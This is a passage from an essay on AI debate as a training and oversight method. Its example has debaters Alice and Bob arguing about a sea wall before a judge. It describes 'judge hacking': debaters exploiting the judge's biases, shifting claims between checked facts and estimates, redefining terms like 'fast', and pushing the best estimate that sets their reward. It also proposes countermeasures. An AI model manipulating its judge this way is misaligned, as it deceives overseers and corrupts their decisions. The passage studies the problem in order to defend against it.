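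The format also gives debaters new things to manipulate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases, and a judge who sorts claims into categories has biases about how to sort them. Alice will try to get "past warm periods are a good guide" listed among the checked facts, and Bob will try to move an inconvenient measurement into the estimates. They can also argue over definitions, which have no obvious place in the three parts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on disputes about AI risk, puts definitions in a separate category, alongside factual, causal and moral premises. If Alice persuades the judge to call a slightly smaller rise "fast", the probability of a fast rise goes up although nothing about the sea has changed, and the agreed loss figures no longer apply.

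A few rules make it harder for unverifiable judgment to return to the factual side. The judge can fix definitions before the debate begins and list a claim as checked only alongside the look-up that confirmed it. When an estimate is given as a range, each end should come with the assumption that produces it, so a debater who wants a wider range has to defend a particular reference class instead of asserting a more extreme number.

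Even then, Bob needs only one respectable reference class that gives a prior below 0.18 to keep the break-even probability inside the range. If the council treats such a range as a reason to do nothing, he wins without showing that the wall is a bad idea. The judge should therefore add a best estimate within the range and the recommendation that follows from it. The developer needs these too, because training has to reward one of the debaters and the range doesn't determine which. But once the reward depends on the best estimate, Alice and Bob have the same incentive to push it up or down as they had before the judge divided the verdict.
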